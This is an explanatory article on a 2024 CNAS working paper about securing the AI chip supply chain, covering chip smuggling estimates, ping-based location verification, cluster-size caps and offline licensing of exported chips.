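# The CNAS Working Paper "Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain"

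## The problem the paper addresses and the earlier report it builds on

*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) is a working paper by Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It concerns AI chips, the specialised data-centre processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies use to train and run AI models. The United States restricts who may buy the best of these chips, mainly to keep them out of China. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri think that restricted chips still reach buyers who shouldn't have them, and that the restrictions affect too many innocent buyers. They propose building security features into the chips to help with both problems.

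CNAS released the paper on 11 December 2024. Of its three authors, Fist is an engineer who once ran strategy at an AI hardware company, Burga worked on the paper during a fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, and Chilukuri, a former Senate aide, directs CNAS's technology programme. DALHAP Investments Ltd funded the paper through the RAND Corporation, the research institute whose staff coined the paper's central term. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the argument is the authors' own. They call the paper a primer for policymakers, and much of it condenses a longer CNAS report published eleven months earlier.

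### Two complaints about export controls

US export controls require a government licence to send listed goods to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. In October 2022 the department restricted exports of AI chips and related hardware to China. A year later it tightened the rules, extended them to some consumer graphics cards and required licences for dozens more countries that it suspected of passing chips on to China. BIS presumes that it will approve licences for most of those countries and refuse them for countries under a US arms embargo. The rules also cover chips made abroad that exceed set performance levels and either contain American parts or come from factories that use American tools or software.

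Fist, Burga and Chilukuri first argue that this system is hard to enforce. An exporter checks a foreign buyer against the Entity List, BIS's list of blacklisted organisations. A smuggler can spend a few thousand dollars to set up an unlisted shell company in hours or days, and investigators may need years to expose it. Smuggling therefore tends to begin with a lawful sale to an approved buyer, and the chips then change hands until they reach someone the rules exclude. Moving a legally exported chip to an unapproved place or user is called diversion, and smuggling is deliberate diversion.

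Their example comes from the technology news site The Information. A smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. This looks like an order that the research institute Epoch AI lists in *Diversion and resale* (2026) under a broker who calls himself William: 2,400 chips, $120 million, and a Chinese electrical appliance company as the customer. If so, the inspectors came from Nvidia, which visited because of the order's size and wanted to see that the buyer had installed such costly equipment properly. Passing such an inspection proves only that the chips were in Malaysia that day. Smugglers have since found cheaper ways to deceive inspectors. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen cited a later investigation in which The Information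 reported that smugglers who had notice of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines.

The paper somewhat understates the range of enforcement methods available to BIS. BIS also uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, voluntary disclosures and overseas checks on buyers, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A series of federal indictments shows that these methods do catch smugglers. BIS is also limited by its budget, and better information about chips would not remove that constraint. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases at $140 million, compared with about $55 million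 a year for BIS's export enforcement.

The second complaint is that the controls are hard to target. Neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell who holds a chip after export or what the holder does with it, so BIS cannot write a rule that applies only to misuse and instead restricts whole categories of chip for whole countries. Harmless buyers face the same paperwork as everyone else, and foreign firms gain a reason to design their products without American suppliers, which over time would weaken the leverage that the controls depend on.

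The authors also expect the burden of controls to grow. As chips and algorithms improve, building a model with a given dangerous capability takes less hardware, so a control meant to keep that capability from an adversary has to cover more and more hardware to remain effective. An endnote names ten places that earlier research had judged the most likely channels for re-export to China, and the authors warn that without better evidence, blunt restrictions could spread to all of them.

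Some of that has happened. In November 2026, the Commerce Department added licence requirements for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). They are Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil (Bureaucracy Times, *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain*, 2026), and all but Brazil were among the ten. Policy has also moved the other way. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip ever cleared for that market. The paper's reasoning holds only for a government that wants to keep a capability out of reach, and that aim can change.

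### How many chips get through

"Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain" cited press reports of particular smuggling cases but gave no total of its own. In June 2025, Fist and Erich Grunewald estimated for CNAS that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the total, to show how widely the totals vary. They modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud businesses as fronts, buy in bulk from server makers or chip companies, and re-export part of the stock. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about 10% of the computing capacity for AI training that China acquired in 2024, within a range of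 1% to 40%.

Tavenner cites a larger estimate of over 450,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 but does not name the source. The closest match is Epoch AI's count of 466,000 chips for the same two years. An estimate from the newsletter ChinaTalk includes the figure 452,000, but in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its computing power. Its count of physical chips was lower.

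| Estimate | Period | Chips: median (90% range) | H100-equivalents: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

These figures come from a comparison by Epoch AI, which estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. On the export side, it added up publicly alleged diversions, about 157,000 chips in all, and scaled that total up to account for undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the volume each might handle. The two estimates overlap, with medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI combined them.

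The result is uncertain for several reasons. Roughly 130,000 of the 157,000 chips come from just two cases, the alleged diversion of servers by employees of the manufacturer Supermicro and an apparent shortfall in the stock of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. The scaled-up total also depends on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI used a median of 25%, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. A detection rate of 10% would imply eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%. The three estimates are also not independent, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI reused parts of the CNAS model.

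Trade records provide a check that doesn't depend on these models. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Customs figures from two countries often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is very large and is on the same route as the paper's own example. Individual shipments are much harder to identify. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a study for the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, which Kondi regards as almost certainly an understatement. The evidence is enough to establish that smuggling is large, but not whether it supplies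 a tenth or half of China's AI computing power.

### The hardware behind the proposal

The paper proposes using hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs), secure components in chips or related hardware that help to enforce rules or verify compliance. It focuses on location verification, which checks that an exported chip is where it is allowed to be; bandwidth bottlenecking, which stops chips from forming a large training cluster; and offline licensing, which makes a chip slow down or stop once its licence runs out. All three rely on security features that chipmakers already sell in some form.

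A security module is a small dedicated processor on the chip that checks that the chip's firmware, the low-level software that operates it, is genuine and up to date. Without that check, a smuggler could load altered firmware that bypasses the exporter's restrictions. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already verify their firmware and block a return to older versions with known security flaws.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected region of the processor whose data and code nobody can read or alter from outside. Nvidia built TEEs into the H100 so that customers could process confidential data on machines they do not control. TEEs could also be useful for export controls, because a chip's holder would find it hard to falsify a reading from a TEE, such as the amount of computation a job used.

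Remote attestation gives that kind of information to a distant verifier. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip uses a secret key it contains to sign that number together with a record of its software. From the signature, the verifier can tell which chip responded and what software it is running. Google already verifies the machines in its own data centres remotely.

These protections are all vulnerable to an attacker who opens the chip and copies its key, because another computer can then use the key to impersonate the chip. Tamper-resistant enclosures, which are physical housings around a chip or server, are meant to obstruct or reveal such an attempt. An enclosure deters attackers if breaking it costs enough or is likely enough to destroy the chip, so Fist, Burga and Chilukuri do not require it to be unbreakable.

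The authors acknowledge that government-mandated hardware has a bad history. Their example is the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device from the US National Security Agency (NSA) with a built-in back door so that officials could read the communications it was supposed to protect. They also give a good precedent, Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones and MacBooks. It lets only legitimate firmware and operating systems run, which makes a stolen device less useful. The authors say a well-designed HEM needs neither secret monitoring nor a back door.

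The distinction is sound for privacy. A mechanism that reports a chip's country or refuses an expired licence gives nobody access to the user's data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, later gave much the same answer when critics of the Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill to require checks for diversion, called it a second Clipper chip. But the comparison to the Secure Enclave is too favourable in another respect, because most iPhone owners want protection against thieves, whereas an export HEM has to work against the person who holds the chip. The technical blogger struct (2024) compared such schemes to digital rights management, the locks that publishers put on films and software to restrict what paying customers can do. That comparison is closer to the engineering problem, because the adversary owns the device and can spend as long as he likes attacking it.

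The authors concede that commercial HEMs are not usually built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the H100's confidential-computing features defend against. This hardly matters to a bank renting processors in a guarded data centre, but it matters a great deal for export controls, because a smuggler has physical possession of the chip. The authors call for more research, some of which AI companies want anyway to protect their models from theft, and do not advocate any particular design.

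### The earlier report

Much of this groundwork comes from the CNAS report *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* says it summarises that report, which CNAS released on 8 January 2024 in collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (CNAS, 2024). The earlier report uses the term "on-chip governance mechanism" for an HEM.

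Aarne, Fist and Withers went into more engineering detail, sketching an architecture in which every high-performance data-centre AI chip would have a hardened security module. The module would check that the chip had valid, current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence specific to that chip. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating. Users would therefore have to install security updates to keep their chips working. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licences periodically, and could withhold one from an owner who had acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement.

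How strong the module must be depends on who is attacking it. The report distinguishes three settings, whose definitions *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) later adopted. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still do not want to get caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend heavily and do not care about getting caught. A cloud company with a reputation and an export licence to lose probably belongs near the minimally adversarial end. A chip already in a Chinese military laboratory, where no American inspector will ever see it, is at the openly adversarial end.

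The proposed rollout follows this scale. Chipmakers could begin with firmware updates that put an early form of operating licence on chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion. The next step would be tamper-evident hardware, on which any interference leaves a permanent mark. This is enough where someone can occasionally inspect the chips. Later generations of chips would move towards full tamper-proofing and need fewer inspections. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading firms could achieve the necessary hardware security with 18 months to 4 years of technical effort, not counting the time it would take for new chips to replace old ones. The scheme would also need a way to track who owns each chip, and some inspections.

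"Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain", published eleven months later, uses a new name, HEM, which comes from a RAND paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues and changes little of substance. The bigger change is which mechanism comes first. The earlier report's executive summary begins with the firmware-based licence and does not mention location checks. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri instead say chipmakers could implement country-level location verification immediately, and they leave licences and cluster limits to further research. They add that offline licensing does not imply a power to shut chips down remotely at will, and that they do not advocate one. A table of three mechanisms and an appendix of components replace the earlier architecture. The paper no longer sets out the three adversarial settings, noting only that defences depend on context and referring readers to the earlier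 report. It also drops the call for ownership tracking and inspections.

Aarne, Fist and Withers made six recommendations in the earlier report. "Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain" makes three: fund research, offer easier export terms for chips with approved security features, and develop technical standards. These include some of the older proposals, such as prizes for finding security holes. The paper drops the most ambitious proposal, an executive order creating an interagency working group, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to get security mechanisms into all export-controlled data-centre AI chips. It also reduces coordination with allies, previously a separate recommendation, to a line about joint research. The paper does not explain these cuts. By December 2024 the Biden administration had less than six weeks left, so it was poorly placed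 to carry out a plan that depended on an executive order, and incentives for chipmakers may have seemed more likely to survive the change of president.

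## Checking which country a chip is in

Fist, Burga and Chilukuri prefer a form of location verification that relies on timing, which chipmakers could add largely in software. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark server, sends a message to an exported chip and measures how long the answer takes. Signals have a top speed, so a quick answer proves that the chip is near. The exchange doesn't reveal the chip's exact position or what it is computing. The CNAS paper covers the method briefly and takes much of it from *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a study by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

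GPS can place a device to within 3 to 100 metres, compared with 10 to 1,000 kilometres for timing. Brass and Aarne reject GPS because researchers have faked its signals with about $200 of equipment, and because satellite reception inside a data centre is unreliable. Locating a chip by its internet address or nearby wireless networks is no safer, since one researcher fooled a system of that kind for less than $120.

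### How a timed reply limits distance

The test is a timed form of remote attestation. The landmark server sends the chip a random number and measures how long the chip takes to return it, signed with the chip's key. A smuggler cannot replay an old answer because the number is new each time. The chip does not need a trustworthy clock because only the server keeps time.

Most AI chips cannot run this exchange by themselves. An unsigned implementation plan, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips* and informed by interviews with seven academics, proposes that the ordinary processor in the same machine relay the messages. That processor must not be able to copy the key or sign on the chip's behalf. Each landmark server would take about 20 measurements in a row and keep the shortest, because congestion can only lengthen a trip. Officials would treat a chip as suspect only if the readings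 stayed odd over hours or days.

If the round trip takes time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip's distance *d* from the server obeys

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance. The round-trip time also includes the time the chip spends signing, which loosens the limit.

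The formula gives only a maximum distance, because whoever holds the chip can delay a reply but cannot make a signal exceed its top speed. A fast reply therefore rules out everywhere beyond that distance, while a slow one could result from a distant chip, a poor connection, or a deliberate delay. Slow replies are common on the ordinary internet. Brass and Aarne cite an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. At fibre speed, a 356-millisecond round trip allows a distance of up to 35,600 km, which rules out nowhere on Earth, since no two places are much more than 20,000 km apart.

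Added delay is a serious problem when locating a chip whose position is unknown. Brass and Aarne describe a 2010 experiment in which attackers used it to shift a machine's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Delay is much less of a problem for export controls if the owner has to prove that the chip is outside a restricted country. The chip then passes only if it replies quickly enough, so adding delay to a chip smuggled into Shenzhen would make it fail by a wider margin.

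### Where the servers have to be

An endnote in the CNAS paper illustrates the test with a server in Australia and chips sold to Indonesia, which lies between Australia and China. It gives no distances, but if the server were in Darwin and the chips in Jakarta, they would be about 2,720 km apart. The nearest part of China to Darwin, excluding its outposts on reefs in the South China Sea, is the southern tip of Hainan, about 4,140 km away.

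Suppose a chip replies to a server in Darwin in 35 milliseconds. If the signal travels at fibre speed, the chip is within 3,500 km of Darwin, so it cannot be in Hainan or anywhere further north. If the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip could be up to 5,250 km away, which does not rule out Hainan. A reply in 60 milliseconds allows 6,000 km even at fibre speed, so the chip could be in Jakarta or southern China, and the reply gives almost no information about its location.

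The result therefore depends heavily on the signal speed the check assumes. The speed of light in fibre is the right limit if the signal stays in ordinary cable all the way, but a radio or laser link could be faster. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum. Brass and Aarne tried the vacuum limit on real network timings and thought it might reject chips whose locations had been reported truthfully in more than half of cases. In the Darwin example, it would reject nearly all of them, because a chip has to reply within about 28 milliseconds to exclude Hainan, and light needs 27 milliseconds to reach Jakarta and return through a perfectly straight fibre.

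Brass and Aarne also worry about dark fibre, unused cable that an attacker can lease to avoid the congestion and detours of the public internet. They estimate that leasing it costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. Dark fibre threatens systems that use normal traffic to estimate how far a signal usually travels in a given time, as the unsigned plan proposes. It is less of a threat to the simple fibre limit, because light travels no faster in a leased cable than in any other standard fibre. To beat that limit, a smuggler has to send the signal through something other than fibre for part of the route, and converting it from one medium to another adds delay.

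Moving the server closer to the chips that are where they are declared to be removes most of the difficulty. The table lists three server locations, each with its distance to the nearest point on Hainan or the mainland and the longest round-trip time that would still rule out a chip being in China.

| Server | Distance to China | Slowest passing reply, fibre speed | Slowest passing reply, vacuum speed |
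|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | 4,140 km | 41 ms | 28 ms |
| Jakarta | 2,730 km | 27 ms | 18 ms |
| Hanoi | about 140 km | 1.4 ms | 0.9 ms |

A server in Jakarta could check a chip across town with plenty of time to spare, even if the check assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Checking a chip in Hanoi is much harder, because a small detour in the network would make a chip that really is there fail. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri hope location checks will help Vietnam and other countries avoid harsher restrictions.

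Brass and Aarne reach a similar conclusion from real timings. They imagine a server in Osaka and a chip in Tokyo, with a one-way signal time of 4.665 milliseconds. At the speed of light in fibre, the chip can be at most 933 km from Osaka, which is just short of China. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 1,400 km, which takes in part of north-eastern China. If a reseller had moved the chip to Shanghai, the one-way time would be 24.24 milliseconds and the fibre limit 4,848 km, so the test could not show that the chip was outside China. They expect a few servers to be enough for each of the Americas, Africa, Australia and western Europe, and want roughly one per big city or subregion in East Asia, parts of South-East Asia and eastern Europe.

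"Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain" raises concerns about putting servers inside China, where the army could tamper with them. It cites earlier research which found that an attacker who controls a third of the landmark servers can shift a chip's apparent position by about 700 km. Servers in China would also add little to a test of whether a chip is outside the country, since a smuggler could delay the chip's replies to make it seem farther away.

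### Tests and early deployment

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a rudimentary version of the test has worked on Nvidia's H100. The paper does not describe the set-up or the results, so the demonstration shows that an H100 can take part in such an exchange, but not how reliably the test can tell which country a chip is in.

In June 2026, Alpay and Alpay reported better measurements in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented Nvidia chips from cloud providers and timed network replies from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices at published locations. Using 167 of these devices as landmarks, they placed a V100, an older data-centre chip, within 270 km of its declared site. For a newer B200, they used 168 landmarks, after discarding one with a physically impossible reading, and placed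 the chip within 44 km of its declared site. In both tests, they also checked 11 decoy locations against the timings and correctly rejected all of them.

An earlier run with only 30 landmarks shows how much the result depends on nearby servers, as its tightest limit was 3,168 km. Alpay and Alpay say they rejected 9 of 11 decoys, but the sites they list are ten decoys and the true site, Sofia. Reykjavik was the only decoy they did not reject.

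These are good results for an easy version of the problem. In the run that Alpay and Alpay list in full, the decoys include Sydney, Tokyo and New York, which are thousands of kilometres from Sofia. Export enforcement may need to tell northern Vietnam from southern China. Alpay and Alpay used the fibre limit, the hosts cooperated, and no chip signed its replies with a secret key. The experiment supports the geometry of the method but doesn't test whether it can resist a smuggler.

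Nvidia has begun to use a similar method commercially. Its Fleet Intelligence software combines data from servers with communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to use the free tool (Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026)). The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not say what would happen to a company that refused (Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026)).

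Voltgrid News also relays two limits from other coverage. CSET puts the accuracy of ping-based methods at about 20 miles at best, which is enough for most borders but too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. The tool also relies on signed reports, which Nvidia supports only for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The CNAS paper had suggested that the older H100 might already have the core functions, but Nvidia's tool does not offer signed reports for that generation, which smugglers were moving when the paper appeared.

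### Costs and the alternative of inspection

Published cost estimates look contradictory because some cover the whole scheme and others a single server. Brass and Aarne think the whole scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, a figure the CNAS paper repeats. They assume it would need several dozen servers at most. By calculations they call extremely tentative, each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those prices, 40 servers would cost between $300,000 and $900,000 over three years.

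Avellar and Grunewald allow up to $1 million for developing the firmware and another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. They credit these figures to Brass and Aarne, whose study doesn't contain the range for servers. That range would fit a network of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. This is several times as many servers as Brass and Aarne assumed, and about four times their highest running cost per server.

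The higher range is safer for planning if governments want coverage near China's borders. The unsigned plan cites research that needed 80 landmarks in Europe to locate machines to within 100 km, and 450 for similar precision in the United States. Fewer could be enough for a test that only has to show that a chip far from China is not in China. Even $12.5 million a year is about a tenth of the value of the 2,400-chip order in Malaysia, but it is nearly a quarter of what BIS spends on export enforcement, so it matters that Avellar and Grunewald expect chipmakers to build the network.

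CSET made the most systematic comparison with other methods. In *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen examined five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory-management tools and geolocation, which includes pings. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what those two methods would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

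That result about cost is strong and plausible, since a server can check thousands of chips in the time an inspector needs to reach one data centre. But the scenarios are all variations on one model, so their number is weak evidence that the model is right. Feldgoise also said that pings have serious limitations and that inspections remain useful for following up suspicious results. He thinks nobody can know how much smuggling the extra trouble would deter.

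Inspectors can examine a chip that is switched off and so can't answer a ping, but copied serial numbers can fool them. In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors also allege that the smugglers set out non-working replicas and that one of the accused posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors check that equipment runs, and say that a signed reply from a powered-on chip could confirm its serial number.

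Avellar and Grunewald also like random return requests, in which BIS would pick a chip by serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy or trade office. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, so a small number of requests would add little work. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective, whereas CSET found mail-in inspections insufficiently secure. The two assessments probably differ over whether embassy staff could recognise a replica or a swapped serial number, which Avellar and Grunewald accept would require training.

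### Copied keys, offline chips and missing owners

An attacker who copied a chip's key could answer its pings from a computer in a permitted country. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its physical characteristics instead of by its key. In small-scale tests, their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy.

Alpay and Alpay built a fingerprint from the time each part of a chip takes to reach its memory. The fingerprint stayed almost unchanged through six hours of heavy use and told two chips apart perfectly, but those chips were different products with different numbers of processing units. Export enforcement would have to distinguish thousands of chips of the same model, and on that question they defer to earlier research. They argue that a fingerprint would also defeat relays, where a machine in a permitted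 place answers for a chip elsewhere. In their experiment, however, the landmarks timed an ordinary network reply and the fingerprint came from a separate measurement, so the machine that replied quickly did not have to be the one with the fingerprint. The approach is promising but does not yet replace a well-protected key.

A smuggler can evade the test more simply by not responding to it. Avellar and Grunewald note that pings cannot reach chips in transit or in a warehouse. A smuggler can also keep a working cluster disconnected from the internet, as some lawful owners do for security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that the Chip Security Act would let disconnected sites use periodic on-site audits instead. The unsigned plan would require owners to report a resale or decommissioning, so that they would have to explain why a chip had stopped responding.

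Under rules like these, missing pings can be evidence of smuggling. In the Malaysian case, regular pings would have stopped when the smuggler unplugged the 2,400 chips, and BIS or Nvidia could have started asking questions within days. They might not have recovered the chips, and a shell company has little to lose from a penalty, but they would have known which order to investigate and which reseller had supplied it.

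The method does not show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve customers of an American cloud company or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would pass the same location test in either case. This is a fair objection to treating location as a complete export control, but not to using it against physical smuggling. Remote use calls for checks on cloud customers, and the rules for those are a separate matter.

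The lack of ownership information is a more awkward gap. The paper proposes using location data to show which countries and companies pass chips to China, so that BIS can aim sanctions at them. A failed ping identifies a chip, but to name the company that diverted it, BIS also needs to know who held the chip at the time. After several resales, the manufacturer may know only the first buyer, and the paper does not propose an ownership registry.

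Brass and Aarne had already recommended a chip registry seven months earlier. Their study argues that if each chip has a registered site, a smuggler who fakes locations must obtain chips registered close to where he intends to use them, which is difficult in large numbers. Avellar and Grunewald would have BIS keep a central list of serial numbers and owners, and also use it for return requests. They concede that tracking resales abroad would need help from foreign companies and governments, which may not give it. A registry would be least complete among small resellers in third countries, where smugglers are most active, but without one it would often be unclear who should face the paper's targeted sanctions.

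## Limiting what an exported chip can do

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but it doesn't limit what anyone does with the chip there. The other two main mechanisms in the CNAS paper, bandwidth bottlenecking and offline licensing, restrict how a chip can be used.

### Capping the size of a cluster

Training a large model normally takes thousands of chips that exchange results every few seconds. Bandwidth bottlenecking would let a set number of chips exchange data at full speed but slow their traffic to any others. Buyers could use high-end chips for most purposes but not combine them into the largest training clusters. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri think this might allow sales to "semitrusted" buyers in places such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates.

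An endnote gives two designs. In the first, each chip holds an updatable list of approved peers. When two chips connect, they first exchange identities, and each slows or rejects the connection if the other is not on its list. In the second, the chips count the devices on their fast network, such as Nvidia's NVLink. If the count exceeds a preset number, they slow down, shut down or limit features needed for training.

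The list has to change whenever an owner replaces a broken chip, which happens often in a big cluster. The count avoids that problem, but a chip or network switch may detect only the devices attached directly to it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests encrypting all traffic between chips and limiting cluster size by controlling the supply of decryption keys. It calls a pre-authorised group a "fixed set" and a changeable limit on numbers an "adjustable cap". The CNAS paper uses "fixed set" for bandwidth bottlenecking in its appendix, but mistakenly applies the name to offline licensing in another endnote.

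A simple calculation shows what a cap could achieve. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might make useful use of 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. With a cap of 256 chips, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take

10²⁶ / (256 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 9.8 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 31 years.

At the same rate, 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the US government. The order was in force from October 2023 until its revocation in January 2025 (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*).

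The 31-year estimate is for one group of 256 chips working alone. If 31 groups could train one model together without losing efficiency, they would need only a year. The cap therefore works only if the links between groups are too slow for joint training.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated how fast groups of 128 H100s would need to exchange data to train or run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. In ordinary training, each group would have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second of gradients, the corrections that training makes to a model. A group that only runs the finished model on text would need about 85 kilobytes per second, roughly 1.5 million times less. They also considered newer methods that might cut training traffic by a factor of 10,000, which would narrow the gap to about 150 times.

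They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which is enough for text but should make training prohibitively slow. Loading the model over such a link would take about 75 days, so operators would periodically need a fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. A much looser idea arose from a BIS request for comment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives its limit as 1 gigabyte per second outside an authorised group. Even if that covered a whole group's traffic, it would be about 76 times what Scher and Thiergart think the newer methods might need.

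### Whether cluster size still matters

The most direct threat to a cap is low-communication training, in which groups of chips work separately for many steps before combining their results. Rahman projects from much smaller experiments that this method could train models above every existing or proposed compute threshold on clusters too small to fall under proposed monitoring rules. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about 1/200 of the old reporting threshold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) found it unclear how far such methods could keep up with conventional training at the frontier.

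Large companies already train across several sites. According to *multicluster training*, OpenAI confirmed that it had used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5, and Microsoft connects its AI data centres through a network that carries up to 400 terabits per second. These examples are weak evidence against a cap, because a cap would block those fast links. But there are lawful reasons to make training less dependent on a single site. For example, *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) presents distributed training as a route to European frontier AI, and research for that purpose could also weaken export restrictions.

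A more basic limitation is that a cap targets pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. Pretraining needs the most communication, and Rahman says fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages that improve a model's skills, are easier to spread out. Running a finished model needs far less communication still. An owner of 10,000 capped chips could run many copies of a model at full speed for surveillance or cyberattacks, because the cap is meant not to slow down finished models. Ansari adds that developers can now improve a model's results by using more computation when it answers, which a limit on training does not restrict.

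A cap could still obstruct the largest pretraining runs, which is the only goal the CNAS paper sets for it, but it is a poor measure of what a buyer can do with many chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* predicts that decentralised training will weaken cluster limits much more than it would weaken licences, which apply to each chip however its owner connects it.

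### A licence that runs out

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version of offline licensing that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. The licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. A regulator signs it with a private key. The chip's owner could request a licence through a web portal or by email, so the chip itself never has to go online.

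When the chip starts, it checks the licence's signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of its firmware. It also checks that the licence names this chip and has a higher number than any licence it has used before. If the licence passes, the chip records the number, adds the allowance to its meter and works normally while the meter counts down. At zero it stops and checks for another licence, and if there isn't one, it does no computation.

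At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, one chip could perform about 10²¹ operations during a 30-day licence (2.59 million seconds). A run of 10²⁶ operations would use up roughly 100,000 such licences, whether the chips were in one hall or in 400 small groups. For a chip running at about 1.7 billion cycles per second, a plausible speed for an H100, a 30-day licence file would have to allow 4.4 × 10¹⁵ cycles. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵, which would last just under a week. Because cycles measure running time rather than output, an owner who kept the chip at its peak rate would get about two and a half times as much work from the same licence.

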